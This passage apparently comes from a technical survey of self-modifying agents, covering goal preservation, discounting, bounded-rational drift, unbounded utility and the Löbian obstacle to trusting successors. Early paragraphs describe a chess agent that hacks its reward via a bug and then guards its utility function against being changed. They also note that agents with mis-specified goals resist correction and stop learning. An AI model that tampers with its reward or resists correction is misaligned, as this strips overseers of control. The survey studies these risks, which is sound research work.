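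| Hedonistic | 5 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 | Keep |

The ignorant agent's tie is the same indifference to self-damage described earlier for the standard loop. The hedonistic agent has a positive reason to change its goal, because it counts its successor's satisfaction as its own. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always installs the constant function. Better foresight does not help, because a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor will be idle still values that idleness at 1 per step.

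One example is a program that plays chess by submitting text commands and receives rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1. After that, it only has to make sure nobody changes its utility function back. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about its survival and would be hard to stop, though in milder cases it might not care whether someone shut it down.

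For realistic agents, the theorem is that if the first policy is optimal, every policy that runs later will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. For example, a successor might act perfectly except after one observation that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The model gives every possible observation some probability, so this flaw makes installing the successor slightly worse than keeping the current policy. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

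This theorem guarantees more about the agent's behavior than about the wording of its goal. The agent may give its successor a utility function that halves every utility, since the successor would make the same choices. It may also install faster code that produces the same behavior. The successor could even contain instructions that would be disastrous in situations it can never reach.

The theorem also guarantees performance only as measured by the original utility function, which may not be the one the designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist correction. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what they value, it will prefer to become an agent that stops learning. It may also remove any built-in exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The guarantee for Wyeth's agent would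 then fail, because it requires every action to keep some minimum probability. The realistic chess player leaves its utility function alone, but it might still tamper with the chessboard program that sends it rewards.

### Hibbard's proposition

Ring and Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that several kinds of agent would use it to fake success. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed calculating utility from the agent's learned model of its environment. An agent that fakes its observations can no longer track the things it cares about. In one of Hibbard's examples, this would lower its long-run utility from 0.875 to 0.5 per step, so it doesn't use the box. But it might still change its utility function to one that makes the box attractive.

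Hibbard considers an optimal agent π\* that chooses an action and its next policy together, and evaluates both by its present utility function. According to his proposition, this agent never replaces itself if the discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and the agent replaces itself only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better to have in charge than π\*, it would have to be better after at least one observation. After that observation, it would choose an action and next policy with a higher combined value than the pair π\* chooses. But π\* always chooses the pair with the highest value, so no such policy exists.

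Everitt and colleagues object that this shows only that one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, whereas their theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties. Hibbard's proposition holds even for ignorant agents. In the example above, an ignorant agent that replaces itself only for a strict gain would keep its goal, because both options are worth 5. It would still choose the anvil, which comes with a guaranteed press and so looks worth 5.5.

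Hibbard argues that the proposition still allows an agent to improve its beliefs. The agent can't use its present beliefs about the future to judge whether other beliefs are more accurate, so it has to compare both with its past observations, which the framework already includes as ordinary learning. It can, however, use its present beliefs about the future to evaluate a change of goal or discount factor. The framework doesn't cover increases in computing power. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes agents that model themselves so that they can estimate what extra resources would be worth.

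### Later selves with different priorities

An agent and its later self can follow the same discounting rule and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the lever agent divides utility by 1 if it comes in the present step, by 2 if it comes in the next step, and by 3 if it comes in the step after that. At the next step, the agent will be able to make five presses immediately or wait one more step and make eight. The agent now values the five presses at 5/2 = 2.5 and the eight at 8/3 ≈ 2.67, so it plans to wait. At the next step, its later self values the five presses at 5 and the eight at only 8/2 = 4, so it makes the five.

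The present agent would gain 0.17 by installing a successor that waits. It should therefore accept a loss of up to that amount to bind its later self, even though that self has the same discounting rule.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed when such conflicts arise. If an agent weights future utility by how far away it is, it will always keep to its original plan only if it discounts at a constant rate, giving utility *t* steps away a weight of *k*^*t*. Suppose *k* is 0.9 and the agent will have to choose between five presses immediately and eight presses one step later. One step before the choice, the options are worth 4.5 and 6.48. When the choice arrives, they are worth 5 and 7.2. Both values have grown in the same proportion, so the agent still prefers the eight presses.

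Strotz described two responses for someone who foresees the conflict. One is precommitment, such as joining a savings club that pays poor interest but makes the money hard to spend. Strotz also took an annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, losing some interest. The other response is to plan only what one's later self will carry out. The lever agent would then accept that it will get five presses and arrange everything else around this.

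Uncertainty makes precommitment less attractive, since people will also give things up to keep their options open. An agent that can choose its successor's goals can avoid this problem by giving the successor weights attached to dates, here 1/2 for the next step and 1/3 for the one after, and leaving it free to respond to what it observes. If this successor learned that the lever was about to break, it could still take the five presses.

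*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) lets the discount function change with the agent's age. An agent can then keep the same relative weights for any two future dates as it ages, so its plans stay consistent over time even if it doesn't discount at a constant rate. The paper also proves that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its discounting is time-inconsistent.

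The agent can lose much more than 0.17 to this conflict. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts a fixed lifetime, which gives consistent plans, with a sliding horizon, in which the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead. Suppose the lever has a spring that stores one more press for every step the agent waits, and the agent can release it once. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one always expects to gain a press by waiting one step, so it plans to release the spring at the next step. It makes the same plan again when that step comes, and never gets any presses. With a fixed lifetime of 100 steps, it would release the spring at the last one.

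An agent with inconsistent discounting still judges successors by its present utility function, as the argument for goal preservation requires. But keeping its program unchanged no longer preserves that function, because the program will assign different relative weights later. (Discount factors also have to keep the total finite, which is a separate requirement.)

### Small errors that grow

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent always finds the best action, which no physical agent does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption. Its "ε-optimizer" may choose an action whose expected utility is up to ε below the best available.

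If the agent can't modify itself, it stays within ε of the best value at every step. If it can, the later loss can be far larger, because the first agent discounts it. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1)δ at step 1, so the first agent may accept any δ up to ε/γ^(*t*−1). No agent can lose more than the maximum total utility, so the worst-case expected loss at step *t* is

$$\min\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigr).$$

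With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the loss is 0.01 at step 1 and grows by about 11 per cent per step. It is about 0.21 at step 30 and 1.75 at step 50, and by step 67 it has reached 10, the maximum possible utility. With γ = 0.99, the limit grows by only 1 per cent per step and takes about 900 steps to reach the maximum, which is 100. Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent's loss can come within a factor of γ of this limit.

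A rare observation can do the same damage at once. Suppose a certain warning light has a probability of 0.001, and a successor would stop pressing forever if it came on. With γ = 0.9, the most this can cost is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may install the successor. If the light does come on, all later utility is lost. (Tětek and colleagues give a similar example but print the rare observation and the common one the wrong way round.)

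Mistaken knowledge does not compound in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the numbers above. If its probabilities are wrong by up to ε, the limit is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is about 1.65. An agent that discounts too heavily also has a limit that doesn't grow with time. These losses can be much larger at first than those of the ε-optimizer, but an agent that optimizes perfectly has no reason to install a successor that would do worse by its own slightly mistaken standards. An agent with several of these faults at once can deteriorate exponentially if imperfect optimization is one of them.

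Whether the deterioration matters depends on why the designers used a discount factor. If only the first agent's discounted utility counts, its total loss is at most ε. But the designers may have added discounting only to make the calculation manageable, while caring just as much about step 67 as about step 1. They could then end up with a useless machine, even though each of its ancestors looked nearly optimal at the start.

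These are worst cases. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself however it likes, that nobody corrects it, and that its errors fall in the most damaging places the limit allows. An agent whose errors are random might do much better. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### Rivals that respond to a goal

Even an agent without any of these faults can have a reason to give its successor a goal different from its own. Economists noticed this when studying firms, where owners who want profit hire managers. Vickers and Fershtman each published a paper on this kind of delegation in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which goals competing owners would give their managers.

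Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 20 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm's owner tells its manager to maximize α times profit plus (1 − α) times sales revenue. With α = 1, the manager maximizes only profit. With a lower α, costs count less, so the manager produces more. The managers choose their outputs at the same time, knowing each other's instructions.

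| Managers with a sales incentive | Outputs | Price minus cost | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.33 and 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
| Only the first | 5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 and 6.25 |
| Both | 4 and 4 | 2 | 8 and 8 |

If only the first owner uses a sales incentive, the best choice is α = 0.75. The second manager sees that the first will produce a lot whatever happens, and cuts output to keep the price from falling too far. The first firm therefore makes more profit than it would if its manager tried to maximize profit.

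When both owners reason this way, they both choose α = 0.8 and each earn a profit of 8 instead of 11.1. Neither gains by going back to a pure profit goal, because that owner's firm would then make only 7.1. An agent that modifies its successor's goals to gain an advantage may therefore start a contest that leaves all the competitors worse off.

The advantage depends on the rival knowing the goal. If the second manager wrongly believed that the first cared only about profit, the second would keep producing 3.33 units. The first manager, who has α = 0.75 and knows the rival's output, would produce about 4.6 units, and the first firm's profit would be only 9.5. A secret change of goal therefore loses money here, and Fershtman and Judd expect owners to want their managers' incentives to be common knowledge.

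Which goal is profitable depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd show that if firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, owners will discourage their managers from pursuing sales. A manager who charges more leads the rival to charge more too, and both firms make higher profits than they would with profit-maximizing managers. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants a manager who maximizes profit. In their model of firms that compete by setting quantities, the managers' goals also approach profit maximization as the number of firms grows.

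In this market, the owner doesn't need to change the manager's goal if demand is known in advance, because ordering the manager to make exactly five units also earns 12.5. The new goal is more useful when demand is uncertain, because the manager can adjust output to conditions the owner can't observe. Similarly, an agent that can't list every situation its successor will meet may find it easier to give its successor a goal that produces the right commitments than to write out the commitments.

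The owners judge everything by profit, so they are still following the realistic value function. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't apply because it assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on its modifications, and here the rival's output does. (Some results on trusting a successor rule out such responses with a fairness assumption.)

### Barnacles

A successor may also keep the original goal and add others. Suppose the lever agent accepts any successor that can be relied on to make 100 presses. One candidate will make 100 presses and keep the floor swept. That candidate might in turn build a machine that makes 100 presses, sweeps the floor and paints the lever blue. Each machine meets its builder's requirements in full, but the requirements accumulate, and the last machine might refuse a useful repair because it would scratch the paint. The added requirements are called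 barnacles, after the animals that build up on a ship's hull.

A satisficer, an agent that is content with a certain level of expected utility, has a similar weakness. If its threshold is 0.6, it will accept the new lever program from the earlier table, worth 0.710. It would also accept a version with an extra requirement that lowers the value to 0.69. If each later successor adds a requirement that lowers the value by another 0.02, four more can be added before the value falls below the threshold. The satisficer would also accept a successor without barnacles, or even one that maximizes expected utility, but it has no reason to insist on either.

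An expected-utility maximizer has a reason not to give its successor extra requirements, because time and materials spent on them are no longer available for its own goal. The motor program in the first lever example was worth 7.2. If it had to spend one step in twenty sweeping the floor, it would be worth 0.95 × 7.2 = 6.84, so the agent would prefer the version that only presses. Even a requirement that doesn't interfere with pressing in normal use lowers expected utility if there is any chance that the successor will have to give up a press to satisfy it, and no compensating benefit.

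A maximizer is indifferent to adding a requirement to its successor's goal if that requirement could never interfere with the original goal. Hibbard's rule of changing only for a strict improvement would reject even that addition. An ε-optimizer is less safe. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, it could accept a requirement that has no effect until step 50 and then lowers its successor's value from that step on by as much as 1.75.

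## When the sums are well defined

An agent can compare two successors by expected utility only if both expected utilities exist. They existed in the lever examples because there were few outcomes and the discount factor was 0.9. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the weighted sum may have no value. If the future is endless, the total may grow without limit. Even if every successor has a finite value, there may be no best one to install, because each is worse than some other. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

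### Adding over outcomes

Fallenstein and Soares allow only finitely many observations, so their one-step equation adds up finitely many numbers. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) points out that a gamble can have unbounded payoffs only if there are infinitely many possible states, so utility can't be unbounded in this case. But the equation covers just one step. With two possible observations per step, there are more than 10¹⁵ histories of 50 steps, and infinitely many if the run never ends. The term EU′ accounts for all of these histories, and it has to be finite for the equation to work.

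If utility is bounded, the weighted sum is well defined even with infinitely many outcomes. If every outcome's utility lies between −*B* and *B*, the sum does too, and the agent can add the terms in any order without changing the result.

Without a bound, the sum can be infinite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays 2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss *n*. Each *n* has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and so adds 1 to the expected payoff. There are infinitely many values of *n*, so the expected payoff is infinite.

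The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, introduced, is more troublesome. The coin is the same, but the player receives 2ⁿ/*n* if *n* is odd and pays 2ⁿ/*n* if *n* is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives the terms 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In this order they add up to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. If the agent instead takes two negative terms after each positive one, it gets

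$$1-\tfrac12-\tfrac14+\tfrac13-\tfrac16-\tfrac18+\dots\approx 0.347.$$

If four negative terms follow each positive one, the sum is 0, even though every term still appears exactly once. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity.

Suppose a successor would play this game once, and the agent's present policy is worth 0.5. The agent should install the successor if the agent adds the terms in the order of the tosses, but not if it adds them in the second order, even though the successor is the same. The order is irrelevant only if the absolute values of the terms have a finite sum. Here they add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

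Expected-utility theory can't rank the Pasadena game below the Altadena game, even though the Altadena game pays one dollar more whatever happens. Sprenger and Heesen's *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* discusses a proposal by Kenny Easwaran that ranks them this way. The average payoff over many plays of the Pasadena game is very likely to be close to 0.693, so Easwaran proposed this figure as the value of a single play. The Altadena game is then worth 1.693.

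Sprenger and Heesen object that "very likely" means ignoring some improbable outcomes, and that the result depends on which ones. An agent will find the game infinitely good if it ignores only the rare huge losses, and infinitely bad if it ignores only the rare huge gains. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified game to argue that the long-run figure may be a very poor guide to a single play. This matters for an agent that installs a successor only once.

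### Beliefs that cover every computable environment

Expected utility can fail to converge for an agent with beliefs like AIXI's even without a specially constructed gamble. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) models an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and gets a number back. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits its data, and each has a positive probability no smaller than some computable lower bound. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't tried yet does not converge.

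The argument relies on how large the outputs of short programs can be. Given a list of all programs, *B*(*x*) is the largest number that any of the first *x* programs returns for the input in question. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program whose output is larger than all earlier ones, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with all the agent's data and then returns something whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as that output. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than a computable function. So for infinitely many of them, utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value, and the sum can't converge. Expected utilities always converge when utility is bounded, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

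*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this to whole policies in a repeated interaction, with a utility function that depends on the infinite sequence of observations. If a program can find observation sequences with utilities above any limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it can also find sequences with utilities below any limit, the expected utility is undefined. Experience doesn't help, because the environments that cause the problem are consistent with whatever the agent has seen so far. Such an agent has no basis for preferring a successor that works to one that does nothing.

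De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no program can compute. It could also care about something other than its observations, such as the lever itself. The theorem then doesn't apply, and whether expected utility converges depends on the particular utility function. The simplest remedy is to bound the utility function.

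### Adding over time

Total utility stays finite if, as in Orseau and Ring's model, the utility of each step lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factors have a finite sum *c*. With factors of 0.9ᵗ, starting at *t* = 0, *c* is 10 and all the steps after step 50 have a combined weight of about 0.046. Even a successor that failed completely after step 50 would therefore lose less than half a per cent of the maximum total utility.

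Total utility can be infinite even if the utility of each step is bounded. The agent whose later self disagreed with it about waiting divides the utility of successive steps by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its discount factors shrink, but their sum passes 10 after 12,367 steps and grows without limit. This agent would assign infinite value both to a successor worth 0.8 in every step and to one worth 0.5 in every step.

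Because no machine lasts forever, an agent's expected total can be finite even without discounting. This is the case if the risk of permanent failure is 5 per cent per step, which gives an expected lifetime of 20 steps. But the agent may not know the risk. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that if the risk is constant but equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some upper limit, the expected lifetime is infinite. Very low risks are improbable, but they allow lifetimes so long that the average is infinite.

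Convergence also gives the agent a way to compare two endless futures by finite calculations. Let EU(*o*, *a*, *t*) be the expected utility that action *a* yields *t* steps from now. A proposed action is at least as good as the fallback if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t).$$

Fallenstein and Soares replace this with the claim that, for all *T* and *T*′,

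$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t)+\sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\;\ge\;\sum_{t=0}^{T'}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t).$$

The left-hand side assigns the proposed action the maximum utility at every step after *T*, so it is an upper bound on the action's value, given its steps up to *T*. The right-hand side assigns the fallback zero utility after *T*′, so it is a lower bound on the fallback's value. If the action is at least as good as the fallback, the upper bound is never below the lower bound, so the second inequality holds for all *T* and *T*′. Conversely, if the second inequality holds for all *T* and *T*′, the first holds too, because the two sides approach the true totals as *T* and *T*′ grow.

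The second inequality still contains one infinite sum, which equals *c* minus the sum of the discount factors up to *T*. If *c*, the discount factors and the utilities are all computable fractions, a program can check the inequality for any particular *T* and *T*′, and the claim is false if any check fails.

In the first lever example, pressing by hand was worth 5 and installing the motor program was worth 7.2. Suppose the fallback is to install the program, and the agent is checking a proposal that pressing by hand is at least as good. After 16 steps, pressing could be worth as much as 5.93 and the program as little as 5.72, so the proposal survives. After 17 steps, pressing is worth at most 5.83 and the program at least 5.87, which refutes the proposal. If the two options were exactly equal, the proposal would pass every check, but no finite number of checks would establish it, so the agent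 would need a general proof.

This form matters to Fallenstein and Soares because their agents have to trust proofs found by their successors. One way to secure that trust is to use an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory justifies trust in the next, and this method works for claims that a finite check could refute.

### When no policy is best

Suppose an agent is improving a design for its successor and can build it at any step *t*, for a utility of 1 − 1/*t*. If it never builds the successor, its utility is 0. Building is worth 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. Every value is finite and below 1, but there is no best step because the next one is always slightly better. Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example for AIXI with general utility functions, in which the agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better to take it one step later.

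In the example, policies that wait longer and longer approach the policy of waiting forever, and their values approach 1. But waiting forever is worth 0, so the value is discontinuous at the limit. If it were continuous, waiting forever would be worth 1 and would be the best policy.

A best policy exists if the set of policies is compact and the value is continuous. Compactness means, roughly, that any infinite sequence of policies contains a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. Continuity means that as policies converge to another policy, their values converge to its value. With finitely many actions and observations, the set of all policies is compact. The value is continuous if the discount factors have a finite sum and the utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, because policies that behave alike for long enough can differ in value by at most the small total weight of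 the remaining steps. With factors of 0.9ᵗ, two policies that behave alike up to and including step 50 can differ in value by at most about 0.046. Discounting also gives the example a best policy. If the agent multiplies the payoff by 0.9ᵗ, the best time to build is step 4, for a value of about 0.492.

Removing the option of waiting forever does not help, because the remaining set is no longer compact.

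Installing a successor often means choosing from a continuous range, such as the speed of a motor, and the choice can change the probabilities of the outcomes. Gupta (2025), in *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty*, gives conditions for this case. The set of actions must be compact, and utility must be continuous in both action and outcome. The expected size of the utility must also be finite, even if one takes the most extreme utility that any action could give to each outcome. Finally, a small change in the action must not make the probabilities jump. Utility can be unbounded under these conditions, provided that very large values are rare enough. (This excludes the St Petersburg game.)

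The condition on jumps is easy to violate. Suppose a motor can run at any speed from 0 to 1, and the value of running it equals its speed, except that at full speed it burns out and the value is 0. The range of speeds is compact, but no speed is best, because every speed below 1 is worse than a slightly higher one.

### Binding oneself

An agent still has to do something when there is no best option. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a case in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple. She wants as much apple as possible, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and she must leave if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she follows this reasoning for every piece,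 she takes them all and has to leave.

If Eve must decide about all the pieces at once, she should choose a large finite number, though no number is best. If she decides about one piece at a time, the outcome depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. A plan to stop after a million pieces is no use if she can reconsider, because the next piece will look just as good as the others. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who cannot influence her later choices is rationally required to take every piece. They attribute her suffering to her inability to bind herself rather than to a fault in her reasoning.

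An agent that can install a successor can bind itself by choosing one that takes a million pieces and then refuses the rest. But the binding has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve had an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1. A successor that lapsed at a small but constant rate would therefore be no better than having no successor.

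Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests rejecting the principle behind this defence, which is that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham says the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. The dispute makes little practical difference for an agent that can write its successor's code, since both sides can agree that it should use that ability.

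### A chain that doubles the stakes

Suppose an agent can stop and collect a payoff of 1, or install a successor that will face the same choice with the payoff doubled. The successor survives installation with probability 0.6; otherwise, nobody collects anything. Each additional generation multiplies the expected payoff by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

| Stop after | Payoff | Chance of getting that far | Expected payoff |
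|---|---|---|---|
| 0 generations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 generations | 32 | 0.078 | 2.5 |
| 10 generations | 1,024 | 0.006 | 6.2 |
| 20 generations | 1,048,576 | 0.00004 | 38.3 |
| Never | None | 0 | 0 |

By generation 20, the expected payoff is about 38 times what the first agent could have had for certain, but the chance of collecting anything is about 1 in 27,000. If every generation reasons the same way, the chain never ends and pays nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a sequence of apparently sensible choices that converges on one worth far less than the limit of their values. (The procrastination paradox, in which agents keep leaving a task to their successors, is similar.)

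The agent cannot avoid this mistake by predicting what its successors will do, because no set of predictions is consistent. A generation should continue if any later one will stop, and stop if all later ones will continue forever. So if the agent foresees that none of its successors will ever stop, it should collect its 1 immediately. But whenever a generation stops for this reason, the next one would also know that nobody after it will stop, so it should stop as well, which contradicts the prediction.

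Discounting by a factor of 0.9 per generation doesn't solve this, because the discounted expected payoff still grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 each generation. The agent can avoid the problem by installing a successor with a fixed stopping point that later generations have to keep, but again no stopping point is best.

A bound on utility solves the problem. Suppose the agent counts any payoff above 100 as worth 100. The best plan is then to stop after six generations, for an expected utility of about 2.99. The generations agree on this plan, because the sixth successor would rather have 64 for certain than a 60 per cent chance of 100. If the bound is 1,000 instead, the best plan is to stop after ten generations, and the chance of collecting anything falls from 4.7 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

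### Should utility be bounded?

The choice between 100 and 1,000 shows why critics call a bound arbitrary. Rescaling utilities to lie between 0 and 1 only changes the units, but the point where they level off affects what the agent does. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on unbounded utility "seemingly ad hoc". They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance of living longer, however small, provided the number of extra years is large enough. These preferences seem coherent, yet no bounded utility function can represent them.

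Bounding utility also affects decisions in which nothing is infinite. Ord notes that someone with bounded utility can't hold that another happy life always adds the same value, however many others there are. Similarly, the bounded lever agent would have to care less and less about extra presses. Vann McGee argues that if utility is bounded, there must even be some future date at which a thousand years of utter happiness would be worth less than a Snickers bar today.

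Defenders reply that agents with unbounded utility will accept absurd risks. Sprenger and Heesen point out that such an agent would give up a long and happy life for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better, and otherwise lose everything it values. The problem remains even if the agent allows for errors in its own estimates. This changes how large a payoff has to be to justify the sacrifice, but some payoffs are always large enough (Russell 2022, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*).

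Sprenger and Heesen also respond to the objection that the value of a game would depend on each agent's personal bound. They prove that agents with different bounded utility functions come to agree on a price for the average payoff from many Pasadena games, and that this price is 0.693, the value Easwaran proposed. Their result does not determine the price of a single game, so two agents with different bounds can still disagree about whether to install a single successor.

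*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives a different argument. Lin values money without limit and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket to a separate but identical game. Lin spends $50 travelling to the stranger's house, where she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, and she could have known this before setting out.

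Russell and Isaacs derive a requirement weaker than bounded utility, that there is no endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. An agent may still regard some outcomes as infinitely better than others. The requirement excludes the payoffs of the doubling chain, with failure as the baseline. But it also excludes Methuselah's preferences if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, and Russell and Isaacs admit that they are not sure what to think.

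Ord proposes keeping unbounded utilities and giving infinite totals more precise values with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. If ω is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. A lever agent that doesn't discount would value pressing by hand at 0.5ω. The motor program, which earns nothing in its first step and 0.8 in every later one, would be worth 0.8ω − 0.8, so the agent would install it. Hyperreal values mostly rank endless futures the same way as an older and simpler rule, the overtaking criterion, which ranks one future above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. They also measure how much better one option is, which an agent needs to know when weighing uncertain prospects.

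Under this method, a game's value still depends on the order in which its outcomes are added. Ord adds them by level of utility, which makes the St Petersburg game worth about log₂ ω, but adding them toss by toss would make it worth ω. An objection that Russell and Isaacs had raised against all such extensions also applies. Every payoff in the game is finite, so a guaranteed outcome worth log₂ ω would be better than the game's payoff however the coin landed, even though the two have the same value. The method also does not help with the doubling chain, because every plan that stops already has a finite value and the plan that never stops still yields nothing.

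## Proving that a successor is safe

In the lever example, installing the new program is worth at least 0.665, enough to justify it, provided that the program never does worse than its own fallback policy. The agent still has to prove that condition from the program's design alone.

### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares divide their agent into a part that proposes actions and a part that checks the proposals. The proposing part, the suggester, can be any program, however unreliable. It receives the observation *o* and returns either an error or an action *a* with a formal proof of

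$$EU(o,a)\ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)).$$

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The axioms and rules make up a theory, *T*, which is usually ZFC, the standard set theory, in which mathematicians can formalize nearly all their work. A simple program, the verifier, checks the proof line by line. The agent takes action *a* if the proof is valid and its fallback action otherwise.

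Nobody has to trust the suggester. A bad one can make the agent miss good actions, but it can't make the agent take an action worse than the fallback unless *T* proves something false. Fallenstein and Soares relate this to Ben Goertzel's aim of building an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The suggester is there to find beneficial actions, and a fallback of doing nothing guards against destructive ones.

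### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose action *a* installs π′, another suggester-verifier agent with fallback policy π′_fb and theory *T*′. To justify the action, the first agent's suggester needs a proof in *T* that installing π′ is at least as good as the first agent's fallback. The suggester already has the one-step equation and the fallback comparison.

It can also inspect the code of π′. Let φ(*o*′, *a*′) be the statement that EU′(*o*′, *a*′) ≥ EU′(*o*′, π′_fb(*o*′)), and let □ with the name of a theory mean "has a proof in that theory". The code shows that after every observation *o*′,

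$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi(o',\pi'(o'))\quad\text{or}\quad \pi'(o')=\pi'_{fb}(o').$$

So the successor either has a valid proof that its action is at least as good as its fallback, or takes the fallback. If it takes the fallback, φ is true because the two sides are equal. If it has a proof, the first agent knows only that the proof exists. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, it needs

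$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi(o',a')\rightarrow\varphi(o',a').$$

This is the step that requires "whatever the successor proves is true". With it, the proof is complete and the verifier accepts it.

The agent never works out what π′ will do after any particular observation. The argument therefore satisfies what MIRI calls the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. The same argument would persuade a designer to build the first agent, and Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use it too.

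### The Löbian obstacle

The natural choice is to give the successor the same theory, so that *T*′ = *T*. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. It applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency:

$$\text{if } T \text{ is consistent, then } T\nvdash \mathrm{Con}(T).$$

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove", and Con(*T*) is the statement that *T* proves no contradiction. If φ is "0 = 1", the trust step becomes "if 0 = 1 has a proof in *T*, then 0 = 1", which amounts to Con(*T*). A theory that proves the trust step for every statement therefore proves its own consistency, and so must be inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so its verifier will accept any action.

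The agent might try to get by with only the instances of the trust step that it needs. Löb's theorem shows that this doesn't work either:

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\ \text{then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof in *T*, then φ". If *L* had a proof, *T* would prove that conditional. *T* would also prove that *L* has a proof, since checking a proof is mechanical, so it would prove φ. This reasoning can be carried out inside *T*, so *T* proves that if *L* has a proof, φ has one too. Suppose *T* also proves that if φ has a proof, φ is true. Then *T* proves "if *L* has a proof, then φ", which is equivalent to *L*. So *L* has a proof, and therefore *T* proves φ.

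In the lever example, a theory that proved the trust step for all observations and actions would also prove φ for all of them. That would mean the new program's fallback was the worst possible response to every observation. If ZFC is sound, it doesn't prove this, so it can't prove the trust step and the derivation fails. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent can't use this argument to approve the new program, even if the program is obviously an improvement.

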